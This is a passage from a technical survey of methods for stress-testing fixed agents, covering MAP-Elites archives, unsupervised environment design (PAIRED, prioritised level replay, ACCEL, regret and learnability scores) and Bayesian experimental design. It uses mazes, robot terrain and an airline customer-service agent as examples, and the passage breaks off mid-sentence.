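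The stored mazes again show that an agent can fail for reasons other than clutter. In one maze with very few walls, the agent got stuck in the top half and ran out of time, but it reached the goal in one full of walls and dead ends.

Very different behaviour can also produce the same average. An agent that reaches the goal in 32 steps half the time and runs out of time in the other half averages 340 steps. A maze with the same number of walls in which an agent always takes 340 steps would fall in the same cell. A tester could distinguish the two by adding the success rate as a third descriptor.

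### Language models as mutators

Random changes work well for walls and coordinates, but a random change to a sentence usually produces nonsense. Language models can rewrite a task and keep it meaningful. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the instructions for navigation agents. If an instruction already seems likely to cause a failure, the model changes the target to another object in the same room. If not, it makes a bigger change and sends the agent to another room.

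*DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) combines such rewriting with MAP-Elites to generate maths problems for training a language model. Each cell holds problems with one kind of setting, such as economic or recreational. A problem's quality is its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on that problem.

In one of the original problems, fog covers 9 miles of a city every 256 minutes, and the model has to work out how long it takes to cover 72 miles. The answer is 2,048 minutes. One mutation moves the fog to a scientific experiment and another adds an irrelevant sentence about rooftops, but neither changes the answer. A third mutation changes the mathematics by having the fog start at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slow uniformly to half that speed by the far side of the city. The new answer is 384 minutes, which is right if the fog slows at a constant rate over time.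 If it slows at a constant rate over distance, the answer is about 399 minutes.

Röpke and colleagues note that malformed or unsolvable problems tend to get low learnability scores, since the model rarely gives the expected answer. But an ambiguous problem could still get the highest possible score, for example if the model answers 384 half the time and 399 the other half. To stop errors from accumulating, the program chooses heavily mutated problems less often and periodically replaces some stored problems with clean originals.

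Simulated users can vary too. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) evolves programs that write the users' personas, and rewards the programs for covering a range of behaviour. Some of the resulting users leave out their order number at first, or answer only one question at a time. A search could also produce unrealistic users, so *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) keeps only combinations of traits, such as expertise and vagueness, that occur among real users.

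### A customer-service agent with seven defects

An archive can also help testers notice when an updated agent has got worse. Yadav (2026) tried this in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, with a language-model agent that handles customer service for a simulated airline. A second language model extracted 30 requirements from the agent's policy and tool descriptions, then wrote a routine scenario, an edge case and an adversarial but benign case for each. These scenarios filled a grid of 90 cells, one per cell, without the cycle of mutation and selection used in MAP-Elites.

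Yadav then introduced seven defects, one at a time. One removed the tool for cancelling reservations, another cut the policy to its first 40%, and a third made the agent transfer every customer to a human. A defect counted as detected if the overall pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The 90 scenarios detected one of the seven defects, while a set of 50 tasks written by people detected none.

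For example, only 12 of the 90 scenarios depended on the missing cancellation tool. The intact agent had passed eight of them, and without the tool it failed all eight. Those failures can lower the pass rate across all 90 scenarios by at most 8.9 points, which is below the threshold. In the 12 that depended on the tool, the pass rate fell by 67 points.

The overall score on the hand-written tasks was even more misleading. The agent failed every task that required the missing tool, but its total rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because it happened to do better on other tasks. Yadav therefore recommends scoring each cell separately. Testers can also calculate in advance how far a defect could lower the overall score by counting the relevant scenarios that the intact agent passes.

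Individual cell scores were less useful for the agent that transferred every customer. This defect raised the share of conversations with a transfer from 36% to 84% on the hand-written tasks, but only nine of the generated scenarios mentioned transfers. Even so, it was the only defect that the generated scenarios detected, through a 14-point fall in the overall pass rate. Variety seemed to help, since mixed sets of 30 scenarios detected the forced transfers in 5 of 20 random draws, while sets of 30 routine scenarios never detected any defect.

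The small study tested one version of each defect on the airline agent and used the same language model for the agent, the simulated customers and the judge. For future tests, Yadav proposes descriptors based on what the agent does, such as whether it transfers the customer.

### What an archive does and doesn't show

An archive shows where an agent can fail across the chosen descriptors, but not how often it fails. Suppose one mouse fails in every maze of a certain type, and another fails in only one such maze in 1,000. A long search may find one of the rare mazes where the second mouse fails, and then both mice's archives will show a failure in the same cell. A cell with low regret is also weak evidence of safety, since the search may have missed the levels where the agent fails.

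To estimate failure rates, the tester has to draw random levels within each cell. If 300 runs in a cell produce no failures, that is enough to put its failure rate below about 1%. Doing 300 runs in every cell would take 2,700 runs for the nine-cell maze grid and 48,000 for MADRID's 160 ball positions. An overall failure rate also depends on how common each type of level is in actual use.

A tester who wants to tell hypotheses apart can use expected information gain as the quality. If the descriptor is the distance between the cheese and the top-left corner, most cells will hold mazes like Maze B, where a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse behave differently. The cell for zero distance will hold a maze like Maze A, where both get the cheese. Its expected gain is 0, but MAP-Elites still stores it because the cell would otherwise be empty. This helps a tester who runs the target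 mouse a few times in every cell, because they will then probably notice if the mouse cannot navigate, a possibility that neither hypothesis allows for.

### Hand-picked descriptors

The person who chooses the descriptors may leave out the one that matters. Fontaine and Nikolaidis measured the distance between the bottles, but not whether one stood behind the other. They discovered the importance of this alignment only by looking at failures. They suggest searching with an initial set of descriptors, studying the failures, and then adding new descriptors for another search.

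*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) automates part of this for navigation agents. A language model compares successful and failed runs, proposes a feature that might explain the difference, and writes code to measure it. One such feature is the share of the route along which the agent cannot see its target. The program keeps a feature only if it reliably predicts failure and adds information that the existing features lack.

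Other methods learn descriptors from raw data. AURORA, an earlier method that Norstein and colleagues describe, trains a neural network to compress each candidate into a few numbers and uses them as descriptors. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, feed video of simulated contests to an image model, which turns the video into 2,560 numbers. With learned descriptors, the tester doesn't have to choose features, but it is harder to say what the levels in one cell have in common.

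Learned descriptors don't always lead to a broader search. Norstein and colleagues compared a search that used hand-picked terrain features with one that used a neural network to measure how unfamiliar each terrain was. The search with hand-picked features produced a much larger number of different terrains, but both produced similar numbers of terrains that the creatures could cross.

Some methods don't use a grid. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) has a language model propose new tasks for another model and discard those too similar to tasks already in its archive. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel and Colas, 2023) keeps explicit categories but has a language model label the programming skills each puzzle requires.

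### Lucky results

Because MAP-Elites keeps the highest score in each cell, chance can distort the archive. Suppose a mouse fails 10% of the time in every maze of one type, and the program tries 30 of these mazes once each. The mouse has a 96% chance of failing in at least one. If it does, that maze occupies the cell with a recorded failure rate of 100%, which no later maze can beat. Even with four runs per maze, the cell has an 80% chance of ending up with a recorded failure rate of at least 50%.

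The simplest remedy is to rerun the agent in every stored level with new random seeds and report only the new results. In Yadav's tests, the intact customer-service agent originally passed three of the seven hand-written airline tasks that involved the cancellation tool. When Yadav ran each task three more times, the intact agent passed only 3 of 21 attempts, all on one of the three tasks it had passed before. The agent without the tool passed none of its 21 attempts, so the defect was real, but the first estimate of its size was too high.

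Testers can also reduce the problem during the search. Bhatt and colleagues averaged 50 runs for each maze. Fontaine and Nikolaidis describe options that need less computation, such as using the results of similar levels to improve an estimate, running more repeats as the archive improves, or keeping several levels in each cell.

### Too many cells

Each new descriptor multiplies the number of cells. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing language-model applications, gives an example with eight features of five values each, or 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At ten minutes per agent run, one run per cell would take more than seven years.

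One solution is to fix the number of cells in advance. The program spreads, say, 1,000 points evenly through the space of descriptors and assigns each level to the cell of its nearest point. These are called centroidal cells. Adding descriptors no longer adds cells, but each cell covers a more varied set of levels, so one failure may displace a quite different one.

Anne and colleagues point out that real levels may occupy only a small part of a high-dimensional space, and the tester doesn't know which part. If too many cells are within reach, levels hardly compete and their quality suffers, but if too few are, the search loses variety. Their program therefore moves the points that define the cells during the search. If a new candidate is farther from every existing point than the two closest points are from each other, the program adds a point at the candidate's position and removes one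 of that pair. The number of cells stays the same, but they spread out over the region the search has reached.

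## Unsupervised environment design

Researchers developed unsupervised environment design to train agents. A programmer builds an environment but leaves some of its parameters free, such as the positions of the walls and the cheese. A program called the teacher then keeps changing those parameters to suit the student, which is the agent being trained. Dennis and colleagues, who gave the field its name, wanted to save developers from having to list by hand every situation an agent should train on.

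A tester can also run these algorithms on an agent that no longer learns. During training, a student's regret on a level falls to zero once it masters that level, so the teacher has to find increasingly difficult ones. A frozen agent never improves, so a teacher that maximises regret may keep producing the same high-regret level. MADRID, which Samvelyan and colleagues used on a fixed football system, avoids this by keeping the highest-regret level it finds for each position of the ball.

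The main theoretical guarantee doesn't carry over to a frozen agent either, because it applies only to a student that has adapted to the teacher. Dennis and colleagues showed that if the teacher and student reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the student's highest regret on any level is as low as any policy can make it. If success always earns clearly more than failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, the student will also succeed wherever it is possible.

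### PAIRED: two agents and a generator

The first algorithm of this kind, PAIRED, trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the student, the antagonist is a second agent, and the generator builds levels for both. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's return from the antagonist's to estimate regret.
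4. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

| Level | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Cheese next to the mouse | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Winding maze that only the antagonist usually solves | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |

The generator therefore gets no reward for building impossible or trivial levels, and nobody has to write a program that checks whether a maze has a solution. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. A maze that neither agent solves gets a score of 0, even if a better agent could solve it.

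Luck can also distort the regret estimate. Dennis and colleagues subtract the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. They found that this rewards the generator more accurately for difficult but solvable levels. In Maze D, where a coin flip decides whether any mouse gets the cheese, true regret is 0. If each agent has four runs, the antagonist has a 94% chance of at least one success, while the protagonist averages 0.5, so the estimated regret is about 0.44 on average.

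Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found another problem with PAIRED. In a car-racing game, it often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. They also note that the generator responds slowly when the student changes, because it learns through many small adjustments.

### Prioritised level replay: keeping the best random levels

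Prioritised level replay draws levels at random instead of training a generator, and keeps those with the highest scores in a buffer of fixed size. At each step it randomly either runs the student in a new level and stores the level if its score is high enough, or trains the student on a level from the buffer and updates that level's score.

The program usually picks levels from the buffer by rank. In a common version, the second-ranked level is half as likely to be picked as the first, and the third-ranked level is one-third as likely. With three levels in the buffer, the probabilities would be 55%, 27% and 18%. The program also favours levels it hasn't replayed for a while, because their scores may be out of date.

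In the original algorithm, the student trained on the new random levels as well as the stored ones. Jiang and colleagues showed that this can pull the student away from the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, towards one that does well on ordinary random levels. Their robust version scores the new levels but trains the student only on stored ones. The student trained on less data but did better on unfamiliar mazes and on copies of Formula 1 tracks.

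A frozen agent isn't trained, so both versions reduce to random sampling that keeps the highest-scoring levels and sometimes rescores them. Rescoring is still worthwhile because a level may have entered the buffer only because its first score was high by chance. But the method can't build on the good levels it finds.

### ACCEL: editing stored levels

ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), creates new levels by editing old ones. It takes a level from its buffer, trains the student on it, and then makes a few changes, such as adding or removing walls. The student attempts the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL adds it to the buffer if the level's estimated regret is high. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms and produced complicated mazes.

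On a set of unfamiliar mazes, students trained with ACCEL had an almost perfect interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results). The next best method, prioritised level replay, scored below 80%.

ACCEL resembles MAP-Elites, but its buffer isn't divided into cells. All levels compete for the same space, so hundreds of versions of one hard maze could push out all the others. A tester who wants varied failures would have to add descriptors.

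Editing also relies on similar levels having similar regret. This is not the case in the mazes with keys and doors that Mead and colleagues used, where closing one gap can make the key necessary. Small edits to an ordinary maze give little indication that the search is close to such a level.

### Estimating regret without a perfect agent

The best possible return is rarely known outside simple mazes, where a shortest-path program can calculate it. The FARR method trains a new agent to its best performance on every level it scores. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of computation when training requires many interactions.

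Prioritised level replay and ACCEL therefore use estimates that need only the student. Many training algorithms already teach the student to predict V(s), the return it will still earn from situation s. The two usual estimates compare this prediction with what happened over the T steps of a run.

Positive value loss averages the pleasant surprises:

(1/T) Σ max(A_t, 0).

Here A_t measures how much better things went from step t onward than the student had predicted. It is a weighted sum of the prediction errors from that step on, r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation), where r is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. Negative values of A_t count as 0.

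Maximum Monte Carlo uses the highest return the student has ever earned in the level, R_max:

(1/T) Σ (R_max − V(s_t)).

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that positive value loss is highly biased because it depends on the student's current policy. They propose maximum Monte Carlo as a partial remedy, but it requires enough attempts for the student's best return to approach the best possible return.

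Both scores depend on good predictions. In a level with a single decision, success earns 1, the student succeeds with probability p, and V is the return it predicts. Positive value loss averages p(1 − V), and maximum Monte Carlo is 1 − V once the student has succeeded at least once. The table compares a student that predicts its success rate correctly with one that cannot tell levels apart and always predicts 0.5. The level in the first row is impossible, and the best policy always solves the others.

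| Success rate | True regret | Positive value loss, correct prediction | Maximum Monte Carlo, correct prediction | Positive value loss, V = 0.5 | Maximum Monte Carlo, V = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With correct predictions, maximum Monte Carlo equals regret and positive value loss equals learnability, p(1 − p). Positive value loss with the constant prediction is highest on levels the student has already mastered, and maximum Monte Carlo gives those levels the same score as levels the student has barely solved.

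A language-model agent often has no such prediction. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses repeated attempts instead and defines regret as 1 minus the success rate if the model has solved the problem at least once, and 0 otherwise. One success in eight attempts gives a regret of 0.875. A problem that the model can sometimes solve may still get a regret of 0, because a model with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts.

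In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single language model writes environments as Python programs and learns to solve them. The model attaches a hint to each environment, such as a partial solution, and SPADE estimates regret as the model's return with the hint minus its return without it. Impossible and easy environments should both score about 0, since the hint doesn't help in either case. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this training beat the strongest method with fixed environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight benchmarks.

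### What "No Regrets" found

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether two scores, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo, identify useful levels. They used JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot navigates to a goal using laser distance readings. They took the agent from their best training run with prioritised level replay, ran it on random levels, and collected 2,500 of these levels, divided equally among ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran ten copies of the agent on the collected levels for 512 steps each and compared the two scores with success rate and learnability.

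Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with learnability and only a slight correlation with success rate. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability, but its values varied so much that it would select mastered levels along with useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's poor predictions cause these results, because a robot that sees so little of its surroundings can't predict how well it will do. The constant prediction in the table above is an extreme case of a poor prediction.

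They also looked at which levels ended up in the buffers during training.

| Levels | Average learnability | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised level replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| Prioritised level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% |
| All random levels tried by the new method | 0.01 | 69% |
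| Levels the new method selected | 0.22 | 59% |

The regret-based buffers were about as learnable as a random sample, and the agents already solved most of the levels in them. A tester would therefore have been wrong to treat one of these buffers as a list of the agent's weaknesses.

The new method, Sampling For Learnability, runs the current agent on thousands of random levels. Instead of estimating regret, it measures the agent's success rate p on each level and keeps the levels with the highest p(1 − p). By default, it then trains the agent for 50 rounds on an equal mix of kept and new random levels before measuring again. It produced more robust agents than the regret-based methods in single-robot and multi-robot JaxNav and in two families of grid worlds. Choosing solvable levels by the agent's true failure rate worked as well in single-robot JaxNav, which suggests that the regret-based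 methods did worse because of poor estimates rather than the idea of regret itself.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts the score because of these findings. But Mead and colleagues found that it did poorly in their mazes with keys and doors. They suggest that looking only at the final outcome of a run may not be enough when a few extra features make some levels much harder.

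### A test on each agent's worst levels

Researchers in this field usually compared trained agents on a small set of hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues objected that such sets are arbitrary and don't measure how an agent does in its worst solvable levels. They proposed a different test:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels that have a solution.
2. Run the agent ten times in each.
3. Pick out the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
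4. Run the agent again in those levels and report only the new success rate.

With α = 1, the result is the average over the agent's 100 worst levels. In single-robot JaxNav, agents from all the training methods had similar averages over the full set of levels, but those trained with Sampling For Learnability did better on their worst levels.

The second round of runs removes selection bias. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) gives an example with 2,000 levels, where the agent has a 50% chance of success in every run. With four runs per level, about 125 levels will have no successes and 500 will have one, so the worst quarter will seem to have a success rate of 19%. New runs in those levels would average 50%. Gilewicz and colleagues run the agent on every level in two batches, rank the levels by one batch and score them by the other, then swap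 the batches.

New runs on the chosen levels correct their scores but don't change which levels were chosen. Some levels will have been chosen because the agent was unlucky on them, in place of harder levels where it was lucky. The reported success rate is therefore likely to be somewhat higher than the rate on the truly worst levels.

This test suits a frozen agent well because it requires no training, predictions or second agent. But it needs a way to tell which levels are solvable, and 100,000 runs, not counting the repeats. At ten minutes per run, a language-model agent would take almost two years to complete those runs one after another.

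Each agent is also scored on its own worst levels, so two agents' scores may come from different mazes. To compare agents directly, Rutherford and colleagues run both on the full set of levels and count how many one solves more often than the other. The levels with the largest differences could also help to distinguish rival hypotheses, as in differential stress testing. Small differences mean little, though, because they can arise by chance. If two identical agents each had a 50% chance of solving a level, their measured success rates over 40 runs each would differ by about nine percentage points on average. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate the difference expected by chance and report it next to the observed one.

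### Newer ways to score levels

Since 2025, several groups have tried to replace or supplement the old estimates. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) starts from ACCEL with positive value loss and adds two terms. The first is a neural network's error in predicting what will happen next in the level. The second, co-learnability, is the average fall in estimated regret across the replayed levels after the student trains on this one. After the same number of training updates in grid mazes, TRACED's average success rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and it used 6% more computing time. Removing either term lowered the average success rate.

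Co-learnability has no meaning for a frozen agent. Prediction error is still meaningful, but it can give high scores to environments just because they are random. The coin flip in Maze D is unpredictable, so that maze would keep a high score throughout the search.

*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) adds a score for novelty. The method fits a statistical model to the situations and actions in the student's recent runs. A new level scores highly if the student's run there contains combinations that are unlikely under the model. In a walking simulation, adding novelty to prioritised level replay increased the share of situations and actions covered from 43.4% to 55.3%, and adding it to ACCEL increased the share from 42.5% to 47.6%. On a very large maze, novelty raised the success rate of prioritised level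 replay from under 10% to nearly 50%, but made little difference to ACCEL.

A tester could use this score on a frozen agent without knowing the agent's rewards or predictions, as long as its situations and actions can be written as numbers. The score would help the tester avoid repeating the same test, but every hypothesis may still predict the same behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

In work from January 2026, Mead and colleagues change both the score and the way the program builds levels. They argue that a hard level is more likely to make the student do worse than it predicted than better, so positive value loss measures the wrong errors. Their score, maximised negative advantage, is high when a run was going well and then went wrong. Suppose a mouse's predicted return is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.9 at a junction and drops to 0.2 after a wrong turn. Ignoring discounting, the new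 score counts a loss of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 over those two steps, while positive value loss would normally count 0. The full score averages such losses over different numbers of steps and over the whole run.

The DEGen generator builds each part of a maze only when the student is about to see it, so the program can reward the generator for individual choices instead of giving a single reward for the whole maze. The new score improved prioritised level replay and ACCEL in ordinary mazes. In mazes with keys and doors, DEGen did best, and its lead grew as the training mazes were enlarged from 13 by 13 squares to 21 by 21. Training took about four times as long.

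A tester who used DEGen would have to save each maze after the run to test a second agent on it, because the layout depends on where the first agent looked.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, measure how much a level would change the student. The program makes a trial update to the student's parameters after a run, records its size and discards it. For a small step of size a in the direction that improves the return fastest, the expected improvement is roughly

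|change in parameters|² / a.

On 12 hand-designed mazes, PACE reached an interquartile mean of 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for prioritised level replay, the strongest alternative tested. In Craftax, a survival game, it scored 0.694 against 0.618, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Yuan and colleagues did not compare PACE with Sampling For Learnability or DEGen.

A tester with access to a frozen agent's parameters could make the same trial updates without changing the agent. But chance outcomes also produce updates. In Maze D, a success and a failure push the parameters in opposite directions, so the updates cancel out on average, but their squared sizes still add up.

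### Easy levels as a rival explanation

These gains are hard to compare because the experiments differ. For example, ACCEL clearly beat prioritised level replay in the work by Parker-Holder and colleagues, but did worse than the original version of prioritised level replay in the mazes Yuan and colleagues used. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore ran 14 training methods under the same conditions on five simulated four-legged robots, with five repeats each. The levels were terrains with slopes, stairs, gaps and blocks.

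The experiments included a control that trained on easy random terrain without scoring or selection. The table gives success rates for two of the robots, first on fairly easy random terrain and then on structured terrain types that no method had trained on.

| Training method | Go1, random terrain | Go1, new types | Barkour, random terrain | Barkour, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels of full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
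| Easy random levels | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |
| Prioritised level replay | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |

ACCEL also begins with easy levels, and on random terrain the control did at least as well as ACCEL without estimating regret. ACCEL did better on the new types of terrain, so its selection and editing probably help. No method was among the best on every robot and every set of levels. A simple scheme from robotics led most often. It moves a robot to harder terrain when it succeeds and to easier terrain when it falls short.

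Part of ACCEL's advantage in training may therefore come from starting with easy levels. This weakens the case for using training results to judge whether a score is useful for testing. Most of this research measures how well the student performs after training, not how much each level reveals about a fixed agent.

### Using regret to test a frozen agent

For a tester, the most useful part of this family is the comparison with a reference agent, which filters out impossible levels and finds levels just beyond what the target agent can do. The scores that take less compute lose some of this benefit because they don't distinguish levels the target has never solved from impossible ones. For example, a mouse that always runs to the top-left corner of a maze will never get cheese from the bottom-right corner. Learnability and the rule in *Frontier Learning* both give that maze a score of 0, and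 DEGen's score would also be 0. A reference mouse that fetches the cheese brings the estimated regret to 1, so the tester would keep the maze.

The reference agent only has to do better than the target in some levels, as older and weaker versions of the football system did in Samvelyan and colleagues' work. But a weakness that the target shares with all its references will stay hidden, and language models trained on similar data may well share some.

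Even a correct estimate of regret doesn't show why the target failed. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which describes the same football experiments, notes that an estimated regret of 1 can occur in two ways. By the formula, either the reference team scores where the target draws against itself, or the reference team draws where the target concedes. The first suggests a missed chance in attack and the second a lapse in defence, so a tester has to look at the runs to tell which happened.

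The hints that Liu and colleagues use could help narrow down why an agent fails. If an agent fails a long maze but solves it when given the route, it can evidently carry out the moves, and its difficulty is probably finding the way. But a hint that reveals the whole solution would help with almost any kind of failure, so the tester would learn more from several small hints, each about a different part of the task.

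## Bayesian experimental design and adaptive testing

Bayesian experimental design starts with possible explanations for an agent's behaviour and uses each result to choose the next test environment. Exam boards use a simpler, related method called adaptive testing, in which a computer picks each question based on the answers so far. Several groups now use adaptive testing to evaluate language models.

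### The cycle

1. List the hypotheses and give each a prior probability.
2. For each candidate level, work out how likely each outcome is under each hypothesis.
3. Calculate every level's expected information gain and pick the highest.
4. Run the target agent in that level.
5. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule and return to step 3.

Suppose we start out thinking the mouse is equally likely to be seeking the cheese or the corner, and it then misses the cheese in Maze B. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply each prior of 0.5 by the probability of a miss (0.1 for a cheese-seeking mouse, 0.9 for a corner-seeking one), which gives 0.05 and 0.45. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a probability of 0.9 that the mouse seeks the corner.

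The first miss reduced the value of another run in Maze B from 0.53 bits to 0.21, and a second would reduce it to 0.03. But if the mouse gets the cheese on its second run, the belief returns to 0.5 and the next run is worth 0.53 bits again. A tester who stops at 99% confidence needs three more misses than successes, or the reverse. That takes 3.7 runs on average and gives the wrong answer about once in 730 campaigns, provided the predictions are right.

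With these two hypotheses, Maze B is always the best choice. A third hypothesis could be that the mouse is lost and finds the cheese on 10% of its runs in any maze. If we include it and give each hypothesis a prior of one third, the best maze depends on the results so far.

| Result so far | Gain from Maze A (cheese in the corner) | Gain from Maze B (cheese elsewhere) | Next maze |
|---|---|---|---|
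| None | 0.57 bits | 0.48 bits | A |
| Got the cheese in Maze A | 0.15 bits | 0.53 bits | B |
| Missed the cheese in Maze A | 0.24 bits | 0.12 bits | A again |

Maze A was useless when the tester assumed that the mouse could navigate. Without that assumption, the tester runs Maze A first, because a failure in Maze B means little until the tester knows whether the mouse can navigate.

Recording more about each run can help as much as choosing a better maze. Suppose the tester also records whether the mouse ends up in the corner, and expects this in Maze B on 2% of runs if the mouse seeks cheese, 80% if it seeks the corner and 10% if it is lost. The information gain from a first run in Maze B then rises from 0.48 to 0.79 bits.

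### Estimating the gain

These sums are easy because there are three hypotheses and two or three outcomes. In general, the gain from level x is the average of

log₂ [ p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x) ]

over simulated pairs of a hypothesis θ and an outcome y. The top line is the probability of the outcome under the hypothesis that produced it. The bottom line is its probability averaged over all the hypotheses. When θ covers a continuous range of skills or goals, that average usually has no formula, so the program estimates it with a second simulation inside the first. This is nested Monte Carlo. With 1,000 samples in each simulation, one level takes a million probability calculations, and comparing 1,000 levels takes a billion.

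Abdulsamad and colleagues point out that nested estimates are biased as well as noisy. The logarithm of a noisy mean is too low on average, which makes the estimated gain too high.

When a test has few possible outcomes, a tester can sum over them instead of running the inner simulation. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) do this for "yes" and "no" answers, and the mean squared error then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of sampled hypotheses. An agent that makes 50 moves with four options each has about 10³⁰ possible paths, so a tester would first have to sort the paths into a few categories, such as "cheese", "corner" and "neither". These categories carry at most as much information as the full paths.

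Variational methods replace the difficult probability with an approximation that the program learns. One version trains a guesser, which sees the outcome y and assigns a probability q(θ | y) to each hypothesis. The gain is then at least

H(θ) + average log₂ q(θ | y),

where H(θ) is the uncertainty before the run. In Maze B, a perfect guesser would assign 0.9 to the likelier goal, and the bound would equal the true gain of 0.53 bits. A timid guesser that assigned 0.8 would give a bound of 0.48. This suits agents well, because the guesser can learn from whole recordings of mice with known goals and nobody has to write down the probability of a path. The tester should score it on new recordings, since a guesser that has memorised its training runs would make the level look too informative.

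Speed matters most when someone is waiting for the next question, so Gautheron and colleagues use variational methods in online experiments with people, where traditional sampling methods can be too slow. Their adaptive ability test needed 30–40% fewer trials than a fixed one.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

A language model can propose both the hypotheses and the tests. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, did this for the game of 20 Questions. The model lists people who fit the answers so far, suggests questions, and estimates how each person on the list would lead the other player to answer. The program then asks the question with the highest gain. The paper gives these illustrative figures for a man born in the 20th century:

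| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the person were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Like the coin flip in Maze D, the music question would have an uncertain answer even if the player knew who the man was.

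Choosing questions this way raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting the model to ask good questions. This gain depended on correcting the model's beliefs. Without correction, the model was overconfident about a few candidates and often named people whom earlier answers had ruled out. Choudhury and colleagues discard the ruled-out candidates and treat the rest as equally likely.

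All this requires many calls to the model before every question. An amortised policy does most of the computation in advance, during training. Hartmann and colleagues trained a language model to play 20 Questions, rewarding it for questions with a high expected gain and for guessing the answer quickly. The trained policy asks questions without calculating any gains. It beat BED-LLM in two of four settings while using less than a twenty-fifth of the resources at run time. Training more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters, but improved that of a 14-billion-parameter model by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

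Learning to ask informative questions in one setting seems to help in others. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) used information-gain rewards to train a model's reasoning on the same game, and the model also got better at questioning simulated patients.

A tester could replace the famous people with hypotheses about an agent, and the questions with environments. The predictions would be the weak point, because a language model can probably identify whether Hugh Laurie is European but may predict poorly how an agent with a particular hidden goal would behave in a new environment.

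### One test at a time, or several

Picking the test with the highest gain at each step is a greedy strategy, and it can miss tests that are useful only in combination. For example, suppose a maze has cheese on the left and the favoured corner on the right, and the camera filming it may or may not show a mirror image. A recorded left turn reveals nothing about the mouse's goal, because the tester doesn't know which way the mouse really turned. A run through a corridor that only bends left also reveals nothing about the goal, but it shows whether the camera reverses the picture. The two runs together reveal the goal. A greedy tester who counts only information about the goal scores each run 0, and would choose a maze that yields only 0.05 bits over either of them.

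Planning ahead avoids this, but the computation required grows quickly. With 100 candidate levels and two outcomes each, choosing one test takes 100 calculations of the gain. Looking two tests ahead takes about 20,000, three tests 4 million, and five tests 160 billion. Gautheron and colleagues describe planning ahead as better in the long run but computationally challenging. Hartmann and colleagues trained a compromise policy, which is rewarded for information from only the next question but for a correct guess within the next three.

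### Telling models of behaviour apart

Cognitive scientists have used the cycle on people under the name adaptive design optimisation, which Daniel Cavagnaro and colleagues developed in 2010 to discriminate between competing models of human behaviour. For example, two theories of forgetting may predict that people remember 39% and 36% of a word list after a short delay, but 21% and 1% after a long one. Asking about one word after the short delay would give less than 0.001 bits of information about which theory is right, while asking after the long delay would give about 0.09 bits, over a hundred times as much.

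Real theories also have adjustable parameters, such as how fast a particular person forgets. Yuh and colleagues separate the two kinds of uncertainty with the formula

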